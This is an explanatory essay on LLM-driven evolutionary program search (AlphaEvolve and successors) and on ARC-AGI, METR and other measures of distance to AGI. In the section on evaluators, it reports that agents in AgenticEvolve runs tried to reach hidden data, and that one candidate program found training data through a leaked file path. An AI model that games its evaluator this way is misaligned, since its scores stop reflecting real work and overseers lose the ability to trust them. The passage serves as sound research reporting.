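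AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch (2023), ran a similar loop on a smaller scale. It evolved a single Python function of 10 to 20 lines, needed an evaluator that finished within 20 minutes on one processor, and drew millions of samples from small models trained only on code. Larger models brought no benefit. AlphaEvolve can edit hundreds of lines in any programming language, its evaluations can run for hours on many chips, and thousands of samples are enough. It also works better with better language models.

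### Multiplying matrices with 48 multiplications

Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices (tables of numbers) by the school method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying it twice, first to blocks and then inside them, multiplies 4 × 4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49. For 56 years nobody found a method that used fewer and worked both on blocks and in ordinary arithmetic. Some methods used fewer multiplications but did not work on blocks, so they did not help with larger matrices. In 2022 an earlier DeepMind system found a method with 47, but it works only in arithmetic with two numbers, 0 and 1.

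Strassen-type methods multiply a weighted sum of entries from the first matrix by a weighted sum of entries from the second, and repeat this with different weights. Each entry of the answer is then a weighted sum of these products. For 4×4 matrices, a method with 48 multiplications has 48 × (16 + 16 + 16) = 2,304 weights, which must satisfy 16³ = 4,096 equations. Gradient descent can adjust the weights until the equations nearly hold, but the algorithm is correct only if they hold exactly.

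AlphaEvolve started with ordinary gradient descent and evolved the program that searches for the weights, rather than searching for them directly. The evaluator ran each candidate program from several random starting points, rounded the weights to the nearest whole or half number, and recorded the fewest multiplications the program reached and how many of the starts reached that number. The second score measures partial progress. Before any program reaches 48 multiplications, one that reaches 49 often scores higher than one that reaches it rarely.

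One of the evolved programs printed in Novikov and colleagues' paper took 15 successive edits. The edits made the starting weights smaller, added random noise at several points, and penalized weights far from whole or half numbers. A specialist might have thought of any of these changes, but the combination worked where decades of effort had not. It produced a matrix multiplication method that uses 48 multiplications. The method's weights are complex numbers, but it also works on real matrices.

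Applied once, AlphaEvolve's method uses 2% fewer multiplications than Strassen's. Applied six times over, to matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, it uses about 12% fewer. AlphaEvolve also improved the record for 13 other matrix sizes, though for 3 × 3 matrices it only matched the 23 multiplications known since 1976. Novikov and colleagues published the weights, so anyone with a computer can check these results.

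### Results in mathematics and at Google

Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems that involve constructing an object with some property. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. The matches are hard to interpret, since many known constructions are probably the best possible. Most of the improvements were small. The "kissing number" is the largest number of equal balls that can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping, and AlphaEvolve raised the record in 11 dimensions from 592 to 593. On a problem of Paul Erdős about overlapping sets, it lowered the bound from 0.380926 to 0.380924.

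Google calculated the percentages itself, using problems its team selected, mostly from suggestions by the mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao. In November 2025 Gómez-Serrano, Tao and two colleagues applied AlphaEvolve and other tools to 67 problems. They noted that a good formulation, or mentioning a relevant theorem, could decide whether the search found an improvement or got stuck.

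The results inside Google are harder to check, because the only measurements come from the company. One concerns Borg, the software that assigns jobs to machines in its data centres. A machine that has run out of memory may still have idle processors, which no further job can use. AlphaEvolve evolved a rule for ranking the machines that could take a job. If c is the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and m the share of its free memory, the machine's score is

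−(c + m + m/c + c/m).

The job goes to a machine with a high score. The sum of the last two terms is smallest, at 2, when c and m are equal, so the rule gives higher scores to machines where the job would use up both resources evenly. In a simulator built from past workloads, the new rule beat the one then in use, and Google installed it everywhere. According to Novikov and colleagues, it recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources.

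AlphaEvolve also made one of the operations used to train Gemini 23% faster on average than a version tuned by experts. That cut Gemini's total training time by 1%, which implies that the operation had taken up only about a twentieth of that time. A 1% saving is worth a lot of money on a very large training run, but it is modest as algorithmic progress. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the whole field's efficiency triples each year, which amounts to a 1% improvement about every three days.

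Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an account published in May 2026, lists much wider use. Among other things, it credits AlphaEvolve with:

- 30% fewer errors of one kind in DNA analysis;
- a rise from 14% to over 88% in how often a neural network found workable settings for an electricity grid;
- quantum circuits with a tenth of the error of earlier ones;
- a doubling of the training speed of a large model at the payments company Klarna.

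These figures come from the company that sells the system and from its customers, and the account doesn't describe the methods or mention any outside check. Some of the applications may also be small. The haulage firm FM Logistic reports routes that are 10.4% more efficient and save over 15,000 kilometres a year. If the percentage refers to distance, the routes totalled only about 150,000 kilometres a year, which a couple of lorries could drive.

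### What evolution adds to the language model

Novikov and colleagues tested whether AlphaEvolve does better than asking a language model for many programs and keeping the best. They switched off parts of the system one at a time on two tasks, matrix multiplication and kissing numbers. Results got worse on both tasks when the model always received the original program instead of its improved descendants, and when the prompt contained no background on the problem. On matrix multiplication, they also got worse when a small model worked alone, when only one part of the program could change, and when the model could no longer revise its own instructions. The results are averages over three runs, and the developers chose both tasks.

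In *ShinkaEvolve*, Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025) of the Japanese company Sakana AI reported similar results for an open-source system designed to need fewer samples. One of its methods for choosing a parent gives each program the weight

s × 1/(1 + n),

where s rises with the program's score and n is the number of offspring it already has. Good programs therefore get more attention, but not indefinitely. ShinkaEvolve also rejects edits that are too similar to existing programs, and learns during the run which of several language models writes the most useful edits. Its main test was to place 26 circles in a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. It beat AlphaEvolve's solution, by about 0.0001, with 150 samples. When Lange and colleagues replaced the choice of parents with repeated sampling from the starting program, the search did worst of all the versions they compared.

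Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested this more broadly in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*. Risi works at Sakana AI, and Gideoni did part of the work as an intern there, so they had little reason to be hostile to the method. They compared ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler procedures on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. The first draws independent programs from a language model and keeps the best. The second draws a batch, shows the model a random selection of the programs that ran, asks for another batch, and repeats this a few times. Neither procedure prefers high-scoring programs as parents. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem.

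Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and the second procedure did so on six. The table shows five of the nine, and higher numbers are better for all five. AlphaEvolve's results come from its developers, who probably spent far more and gave it more expert knowledge.

| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent samples | Samples shown earlier programs |
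|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| 26 circles in a square | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Heilbronn triangles (spreading out points) | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Sums and differences of sets | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |

How people set up the problem mattered more than which search method they used. On a problem about functions and their frequencies, AlphaEvolve and three other methods all lowered the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then reformulated the problem so the programs searched a larger class of functions. The three methods they ran all reached 0.3482, a further improvement about twenty times as large as the first.

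They also found that ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for the circle problem contains a page of expert hints. ShinkaEvolve reached its published result in all three runs with the hints, but in only one of three with a bare description of the problem. Part of its efficiency therefore came from the hints that people wrote into the prompt.

The comparison is limited because Gideoni and colleagues could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, and a larger budget might favour the more elaborate system. However, they cite a 2026 study of formal proofs in which a very simple procedure was competitive with AlphaEvolve at hundreds of dollars per experiment. The kissing number problem is still an exception, because AlphaEvolve is far ahead on it. AlphaEvolve's unknown budget may explain the gap, but this is also the problem on which a program most obviously has to extend an earlier construction.

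### A case where sampling fails

*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra, 2026) reports a large advantage for evolution. Before an agent can learn a task by reinforcement learning, someone has to decide what it observes and which events earn it a reward. The paper's system, LIMEN, evolves programs that specify both. It scores each candidate program by training agents from scratch with those observations and rewards and measuring how often they succeed.

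In one task, an agent in a small grid world had to put one object next to another. Thirty programs drawn independently from Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 2.1% of the time on average, while the best of 30 evolved programs succeeded 97% of the time. Comparing an average with a maximum exaggerates the difference, but the best independent program also fell far short of the evolved one on this task and on the three others where Jaswal and colleagues compared them. On a harder task with several rooms, the independent programs averaged 0.8% and the evolved program reached 76%, but three of five evolutionary runs never got above 10%.

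These results are easier to reconcile with those of Gideoni and colleagues than they seem. Suppose a good program needs k separate improvements, and the model gets each one right with probability p in any attempt. Independent sampling must get them all right in the same program, which takes (1/p)ᵏ attempts on average. A search that keeps each improvement as it finds it takes about k/p. With three improvements and p = 1/2, sampling takes 8 attempts and the search takes 6, so the more elaborate method is hardly worth using. With five improvements and p = 1/10, sampling takes 100,000 attempts and the search takes 50.

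The circle problem is probably of the first kind. The language model was trained on a great deal of text about packing, and the program it writes can call a standard optimisation routine that does most of the searching. Writing observations and rewards for an unfamiliar simulated world is closer to the second kind, because the model's guesses can't be judged until an agent has trained on them. AlphaEvolve's matrix program took fifteen edits, which also suggests a long chain of improvements. On this account, a stronger language model, with a higher p, moves problems from the second kind to the first, and evolution would then matter mainly for problems at the edge of what the model can solve in one attempt.

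The two studies also use different simple baselines. The better of Gideoni and colleagues' two simple procedures shows the model earlier programs, whereas Jaswal and colleagues compared LIMEN only with independent samples, which get no feedback. LIMEN's prompts contain the parent's code and success rate, recent failures and error messages. With only 30 candidates per run, its islands and archive had little time to affect the search. The simplest interpretation of both studies is that search often needs feedback from earlier attempts but often doesn't need elaborate methods for choosing parents. A direct test would be to run Gideoni and colleagues' better procedure on LIMEN's tasks, which neither group did.

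### Agents that experiment before they submit

In the newest systems, the language model does much more between evaluations. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, October 2026) describes one such system. On each island, a single agent carries on a long conversation in which it edits a program, writes its own test scripts and runs them. The agent decides when to submit a program to the official evaluator.

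One of their tasks is bin packing. Items of size 20 to 100 arrive one at a time, and the program must place each in a bin of capacity 150, using as few bins as possible. The usual rule, Best Fit, puts each item in the bin where it will leave the least space. In one run the agent first generated 400 practice sequences and examined where Best Fit wasted capacity. It found that 58% of the waste was in gaps smaller than 20, which no item can fill.

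The agent then estimated U(L), the space that a bin with L units free would eventually waste. U(L) equals L when L is below 20, and is only about 7 to 11 for larger spaces. The agent's new rule places an item of size s where U(L) − U(L − s) is highest, which adds the least expected waste. For example, if an item has size 35 and two bins have 50 and 70 units free, Best Fit puts it in the first bin and wastes the remaining 15 units. The new rule puts it in the second, which still has room for another item. The agent's first submission reduced the excess over a theoretical minimum number of bins from 6.6% to 5.4%.

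Peng and colleagues ran AgenticEvolve with three inexpensive language models and compared it with OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve's method. On a standard set of packing problems, AgenticEvolve's final programs used 2.9% to 4.1% more bins than the minimum, depending on the model, compared with 5.0% to 5.5% for OpenEvolve's programs, 5.3% for the rule FunSearch had found, and 5.8% for Best Fit. Across this task and a factory-scheduling task, AgenticEvolve reached OpenEvolve's final quality within 20 official evaluations in five of six cases, while OpenEvolve had run for 180 rounds. On bin packing, AgenticEvolve cost less per run than OpenEvolve with one model ($1.08 against $3.06) but more with another ($4.48 against $0.69).

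Without the agent's experiments, AgenticEvolve did no better than OpenEvolve, so its advantage came from those experiments. The long conversation alone made no clear difference. Peng and colleagues leave open how much of the evolutionary algorithm such an agent still needs. The language model first replaced random mutation and now chooses parents and designs experiments, so what remains of the evolutionary algorithm is mainly an archive and an independent score.

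### The need for an evaluator

All of these systems need that score to work. Novikov and colleagues say AlphaEvolve's main limitation is that it needs an automated evaluator, and they left out tasks that require manual experiments. Lange and colleagues report the same limitation for ShinkaEvolve, as do Jaswal and colleagues for LIMEN. Nearly all the successes on Google DeepMind's list from 2026 are improvements in quantities that a computer can measure, such as errors, running times, storage and distance.

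Most work people do has no evaluator of this kind. Nobody can write a function that returns the quality of a school curriculum, a peace negotiation or a choice of research topic. People disagree about what a good result would be, the outcome may take years to appear, and nobody can run the same situation again with a different decision. Byrnes's objection, that an outer search learns too little when each trial takes months, applies here too. AGI would have to do this kind of work, so on this argument AlphaEvolve's successes are weak evidence of how near AGI is.

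Besides supplying the evaluator, the people who use these systems choose the problem, write the starting program and decide what form a solution may take. The reformulated frequency problem shows how much that last choice can matter. A system that made these choices itself would search a much larger space, and it could not work out which other formulations to try from the score for one fixed formulation.

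One way to deal with slow evaluation is to find a quick test that predicts the slow result. Lange and colleagues did this for language models that consist of many small networks, called experts, only a few of which are active at a time. The training formula for these models includes a term meant to spread the work evenly among the experts. ShinkaEvolve tried 30 versions of this term on a model with 556 million parameters. The best version then gave consistently better results than a widely used alternative on a model five times as large, trained on about fifteen times as much text. This result weakens Byrnes's objection for improvements that show up early and persist at larger scale, but not for abilities that appear only after long training.

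The more ambitious reply is that language models can learn to judge. People often recognise a good essay or plan that they could not have written, and a model trained on enough human judgements might do the same for any kind of work. AlphaEvolve can already use a language model to grade qualities that are hard to put into code, such as a program's simplicity. Novikov and colleagues had not optimised it for this, but they cite Google's AI co-scientist, in which language models rank scientific hypotheses written in prose. They suggest combining the two approaches, with models judging broad ideas and code testing the details.

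A judge can be useful without being very accurate. Suppose the candidates' true quality and the judge's random errors are both normally distributed with the same standard deviation. Picking the candidate with the highest score then gives, on average, 1/√2 (about 71%) of the improvement that a perfect judge would give.

The winner of a search will also look better than it is. Gideoni and colleagues used several methods to search for "scaffolds", programs that call a language model repeatedly to solve competition mathematics, and scored each scaffold three times on 30 questions. The number of repetitions they say a precise score would need implies that such a test has a random error of at least two percentage points. The best of 50 equally good scaffolds would then look about five points better than it was. The winners scored more than ten points lower on a fresh set of questions, probably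 in part because the new questions were harder. All of them did worse than asking the model several times and taking the most common answer. Repeating the tests for the most promising scaffolds largely solved the problem.

Evaluator errors that a candidate can exploit are more serious than random ones, because a search will find them and build on them. Even evaluators written in code can have such errors. In an early run of AgenticEvolve's comparison version, a candidate program located the training data using a file path from an error message. Peng and colleagues then restricted the error messages. Agents still tried to reach hidden data in later runs, but an audit found no successful attempts. A programmer can close a gap like that once somebody notices it. If the judge is a language model, the equivalent is a plausible but wrong answer that the model accepts, and only someone who knows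 enough to recognize the mistake will notice it.

The reply therefore depends on whether a model that learned to judge cases with known outcomes can still reliably judge cases without them while a search optimizes for the scores it gives. None of these studies tested that. Their strongest results all come from evaluators that ran code and measured what it did.

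## Test scores as a measure of the remaining distance

AlphaEvolve and similar systems search for hours or days to produce a reusable program. Test-time search, in which a trained model explores possible answers to a question, is quicker but produces only an answer to that question. It accounts for much of the recent rise in AI test scores, including those on ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles started by the AI researcher François Chollet to measure how well machines learn new skills.

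### From game trees to written reasoning

DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) learned chess, shogi and Go from nothing but the rules. Its neural network looks at a position and returns a probability for each legal move, along with an estimate of who will win. Before AlphaZero moves, a tree search tries out continuations. At each branch it takes the move a with the highest value of

Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + n(a)).

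Q(a) is the average estimated result of the lines already explored through move a, P(a) is the network's probability for the move, n(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries for all moves, and c is a constant. Early on, the search mostly follows the network's suggestions. As n(a) grows, the second term shrinks, so a move that looked promising but keeps leading to lost positions gets fewer tries.

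AlphaZero's search usually finds better moves than its network's first guesses. AlphaZero therefore trains the network to predict those moves, and the improved network guides a better search in the next game. Silver and colleagues measured the search's contribution in their 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero, a predecessor that played only Go. The network alone reached 3,055 on the Elo scale, also used to rate chess players, and the network with search reached 5,185. Taken literally, that difference means the version with search would win about 200,000 games for every one it lost to the network alone.

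Reasoning models, which began with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024, explore by writing a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. They may try an approach, run into a contradiction and go back. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers makes the behaviors that lead to correct answers more common.

This differs from AlphaZero's method in several ways, although people often describe it as the same method applied to language. The rules of Go determine exactly what a move does and who has won, but when a model writes "so x must be even", only the network that wrote the step is there to judge it. The model also writes one line of text, which keeps its abandoned attempts, instead of building a search tree. AlphaZero's search supplies a better target for every move, while a reasoning model commonly gets one reward at the end of a long text. AlphaZero also never runs out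 of suitably hard practice, because it plays against itself.

The lack of an outside check matters most. Suppose a model solves a problem in 5% of its attempts. A hundred independent attempts will include a correct one with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%, so a program that can recognise a correct answer will nearly always find one. Without such a program, the usual method is to take the most common answer. If one particular wrong answer turns up in 10% of attempts, more attempts only make it more likely to be chosen over the correct one. ARC-AGI puzzles allow a partial check, because a solver can test a proposed rule on the examples but not on the final question.

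### One puzzle and its early solvers

Chollet published the first puzzles in 2019, while working at Google, with a paper that defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. A high score on a familiar task may only reflect practice, so he gave every puzzle its own rule. According to Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026), a puzzle has two to six examples, each a pair of coloured grids no larger than 30 by 30 cells. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

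In one puzzle from the public training set, the input is a 3 × 3 grid with some cells coloured and the rest black. The output is a 9 × 9 grid made up of nine 3 × 3 blocks, one for each input cell. If the cell is coloured, its block is a copy of the whole input, and if the cell is black, its block is all black. For instance, if only the four corners of the input are coloured, the output has four copies of the pattern, one in each corner.

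There are 10⁸¹ ways to colour a 9 × 9 grid, so guessing the output is hopeless. But a program of a line or two produces it, and running a candidate program on the examples shows whether it works, so the puzzles suited program search. The winner of the first public contest, in 2020, was a brute-force program by Johan Sokrates Wind. It tried short chains of grid operations, such as cropping and reflecting, from a list of 142, and solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles. A list that long gives about 400 million chains of four operations and about 10¹⁷ chains of eight, so the method soon needs too much computation. ARC Prize, the organisation that now runs the tests, later pooled the results of all the 2020 entries and found that together they had solved 49% of the hidden puzzles, with methods that nobody regarded as a step towards general intelligence.

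In 2024 researchers began using language models to write the candidate programs. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research sampled about 8,000 Python programs per puzzle from GPT-4o, kept those that did best on the examples, and had the model repair them. This solved about half of a public set of puzzles. Later that year Jeremy Berman ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet in an evolutionary loop much like AlphaEvolve's, scoring programs on the examples, and reached 53.6% on a hidden set.

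OpenAI's o3 then did better without writing programs for a computer to test. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025) reports that the December 2024 preview version scored 75% at $200 per puzzle and 88% at over $1,000. The higher score still depended on some external search, which sampled 1,024 answers to each puzzle and chose among them. OpenAI had also trained the model on public ARC puzzles.

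### Do models absorb the search?

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It looks like the first version, but its puzzles are harder to solve by brute force, often because several rules interact or because the rule depends on the context. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report, cites a study in which people without any training could solve every puzzle. The version of o3 that OpenAI released to the public scored 3%. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, took this as a sign that AGI was more than five years away, and predicted that models two years later would be only "somewhat better". Little more than a year later, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported that a single model had scored 90.4%. The post was badly wrong about progress on the test, though it could still be right about AGI.

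As scores rose from 3% to 90%, outside developers repeatedly took the lead by building a search around someone else's model, and a model on its own then caught up.

| Search built around a model | Score | Model that caught up | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeremy Berman, September 2025 | 29.4% | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 31.1% |
| Poetiq, December 2025 | 54% | GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | 54.2% |
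| Johan Land, February 2026 | 72.9% | Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | 77.1% |

Berman's later system evolved instructions in English instead of programs. Poetiq, a start-up, built what ARC Prize calls a refinement loop, in which the model proposes a solution, gets feedback and revises it. The loop ran on Gemini 3 Pro and cost $30 per puzzle, according to Longterm Wiki (2025). The best verified commercial model at the time was Claude Opus 4.5, which ARC Prize (2025) lists at 37.6% for $2.20 per puzzle. Land's system combined many approaches, mostly using GPT-5.2.

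Prices fell even faster on the older puzzles. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis* reports that Gemini 3 Pro matched o3-preview's 75% on ARC-AGI-1 for $0.49 per puzzle, about 1/400 of the price eleven months earlier.

A model might absorb a search by training on what the search finds. One of the prize-winning papers in ARC Prize (2025) describes SOAR, a system in which a language model evolves programs and then trains on the results. A program that fails its intended puzzle is still a correct answer to a different one, the puzzle whose outputs it produces, so SOAR relabels it and adds it to the training data. This process is close to AlphaZero's loop, with programs in place of moves. The reinforcement learning that companies use on reasoning models has a similar effect when it rewards a text that explores several ideas and ends in the right answer.

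The table alone does not show that this happened at Google or OpenAI, because models also improve when they are larger or have seen more similar puzzles. In 2025, ARC Prize noticed that Gemini 3 Deep Think translated numbers into the colours used in ARC puzzles in its written reasoning, although the prompt gave only numbers and never mentioned ARC. The training data must have contained a good deal of material about the test. Some of the search has also moved onto the companies' own servers rather than disappeared. Products such as GPT-5.2 Pro use extra computation there for each answer, and outsiders can't tell whether one line of reasoning or many led to the result.

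On these puzzles, external search gave a lead that lasted weeks or months. The examples in each puzzle provided both the models and the search programs with a built-in way to check their work, so the pattern may not extend to tasks that lack one.

### High scores from small systems

Some systems that do well on ARC puzzles cannot hold a conversation. Cognizant's network has 75 million parameters, trained from scratch on ARC data, and it solved about 76% of a public ARC-AGI-1 set with two tries per puzzle. Training and testing together took a little over four hours on one chip. On ARC-AGI-2, the network scored about 17%. The team built it only to generate candidate grids for an evolutionary search, which they wanted to guide with a learned evaluator. The evaluator worked less well than the team had hoped, which is slight evidence against relying on learned judges.

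CompressARC, another of the 2025 prizewinners, trains only on the puzzle it is solving. It looks for the shortest description of that puzzle and scores 20% to 34% on ARC-AGI-1, but only about 4% on ARC-AGI-2. Case and Danger (2026), in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, used no neural networks. Their evolutionary search over programs, helped by hand-written pattern detectors, solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each. The search and NVARC, the neural system that had won the 2025 contest with 24%, together scored 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard.

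A 75-million-parameter puzzle solver has scored 76%, the same score that made o3 famous, yet nobody would place it three-quarters of the way to AGI. Whether that score is evidence of general intelligence depends on how the system reached it, and in particular on whether the system can do other things that nobody prepared it for.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small turn-based games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the player gets no instructions and has to act to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. To set a human baseline, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level.

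The scoring makes low numbers hard to interpret. ARC Prize originally scored each level by dividing the human number of actions by the model's and squaring the result. A model that solved a level in ten times as many actions as a person therefore got 1% for it. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games is about people collectively, because ten people tried each game and ARC Prize kept it if at least two of them completed every level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official logs that the average tester would have scored 48%. Bedi (2026), in *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, uses a human baseline of 95.4, presumably for a different group of players.

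At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 7.8%, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. On 3 September, ARC Prize published two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%. The two scores differ because of the *harness*, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a way to act during a test.

### What the harness changed

ARC Prize's Standard harness discards the model's private reasoning after every action, though the model can carry forward notes and must choose what to put in them. The Provider Adapter harness, which produced the 99.9%, keeps the reasoning from one action to the next. When the record of the game grows too long, the model summarises the older part instead of losing it, a process called *compaction*.

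OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in July. ARC Prize's earlier *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* compared those two models' reasoning with a correct strategy for each public game to find faults in their play. OpenAI's researchers examined Sol's attempts in a similar way and attributed much of its confusion to the harness. Sol had to work out the game again at every move, and it lost the oldest moves once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that a fair comparison between companies requires the same setup for all of them.

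Astra's results show how much depends on this. The reasoning setting controls how much the model may think before each action.

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with its reasoning switched off in one harness beat Astra at full effort in the other by 34 points. A model with no private reasoning has hardly any to preserve, so the gain in that row presumably comes from a better record of the game itself. In the standard column, oddly, Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little. One possible explanation is that a model without private reasoning thinks in its notes, which survive, while at the low setting it thinks privately and loses the result.

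So Astra could already work out the games, but under the Standard harness it did badly at writing down, at every step, everything it would need later. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to do that, and will keep reporting both scores. OpenAI replies that its models train and work with their reasoning retained, and that testing them otherwise measures a situation no customer encounters. OpenAI has the better argument about the distance to AGI, because the adapter gave Astra no knowledge of the games, only a memory that lasted the length of a game. Some harnesses do supply part of the understanding. One that outside researchers designed with a few public games in mind raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, and left it at 0% on another.

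The popular comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8% mixes results from the two harnesses. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large gain for a single generation of models.

Action counts support the view that Astra learns quickly. With the adapter and maximum reasoning, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected models to keep needing much more trial and error than people. Astra's run was far more expensive than human testing, however. It cost $17,332, enough for about 1,350 human attempts at the roughly $12.78 ARC Prize paid testers per game attempted, and many times the number of games in the test. The action count also excludes both the text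 the model was trained on and a human player's years of handling objects and playing other games.

In a third setup, ARC Prize let Astra write and run its own code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, added others for combat and moving patrols, and used a fourth to check its predictions against what happened. Astra wrote a search program for each game after deciding what the game was, whereas in 2020 a person had to write one for each kind of puzzle.

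### Scores since September

ARC Prize's *Results*, which run to 20 November 2026, show several models at or near the top of all three tests, and smaller models that do very well on two but fail the third.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
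| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| Mercury 3 Preview | 88.5% | 61.8% | 0.17% |

The list does not separate results from the two harnesses, so the difference in harness could explain some of the gap. But even a threefold gain like Sol's would leave Inkling 2 Small below 8%. Its 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 would have been the highest score in the world in early February 2026, yet evidently did not require the ability to explore an unfamiliar situation. Anyone who treated ARC-AGI-2 as a measure of general learning would have badly overestimated this model.

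The games can also stop being new. Bedi, whose company Agno sells software for AI agents, reports that an agent using GPT-5.6 won all 183 levels of the 25 public games. In Agno's *ARC-AGI Arcade*, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 37.33 on its own and 96.42 after reading manuals that the stronger model had written. These are a vendor's figures on public games, and the test no longer measures learning from scratch when a model has a manual. They still give some support to Brockman's view that notes can do much of what memory does, since one model's experience helped another without retraining.

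The annual contest has stricter conditions, including a requirement that winners publish their methods. *ARC-AGI-3 Competition*, by ARC Prize, lists a $700,000 prize for the first eligible agent to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize (2026) reports that one of the three winning teams at the first milestone, in June, built extra components around an open model but got its best score with all of them switched off. The entry's author also found that success on the public games did not reliably predict success on the hidden ones. Submissions closed on 2 November, and ARC Prize plans to announce the results on 4 December 2026.

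### Attempts to score the gap itself

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks and colleagues tried to express the whole distance as one number. They started from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which most modern intelligence tests follow. The theory divides intelligence into broad abilities such as reasoning, memory and visual processing. They chose ten of these abilities, weighted them equally, and tested models on each with tasks like those psychologists use. A score of 100% represents a well-educated adult. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

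A straight line through those two points reaches 100% in early 2029, but the scores for individual abilities make that line look much less useful. GPT-5 earned all 10 points in mathematics and in reading and writing, but both it and GPT-4 scored zero for storing new long-term memories, so extending that trend to 2029 still gives zero. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with 90% overall and no lasting memory would still be badly impaired. They also describe how developers hide the weakness by giving models very long contexts. Compaction in ARC-AGI-3 is a similar workaround. The third version of their paper still shows only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so there is no official figure for a model like Astra, which would surely score higher for reasoning but might not for memory.

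The AGI Society, which publishes the field's journal, covered a wider range of tests in its comparison for Astra. These included Turing's imitation game, Nilsson's employment test, in which a machine must do the jobs people do for a living, and Wozniak's coffee test, in which a robot must make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. For the imitation game, and for the Lovelace test of whether a machine can create something its designers can't explain, the Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. Nobody had tried several of the other tests on Astra. The Society concludes that no empirical test of AGI is generally accepted.

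It also warns against adding up the achievements of different systems. Within days of Astra's release, OpenAI announced a proposed proof of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An unreleased model produced the proof, and Astra only helped formalise and verify it. A company may have one model that proves theorems and another that runs an office, but no single system that does both.

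METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures distance in time. It collects tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity and records how long skilled people take over each one. It then fits a curve to a model's results, in which the chance of success on a task of length t is

1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ).

Here b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's *time horizon*, the task length t at which its chance of success is one half. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, and reports that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. METR corrected its method in March, which lowered recent values by up to 20%, or about a month's progress at that pace.

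Unlike a percentage, this measure has no built-in maximum, but the available tasks limit how high it can go. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, tested in March 2026, at "at least 16 hours" and says that measurements of longer horizons are unreliable with its current tasks. When a model succeeds at nearly every task, there are too few failures to show the task length at which its success rate falls to one half, so the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve relating success to task length. Adding longer tasks is expensive because it means paying experts to spend weeks on them.

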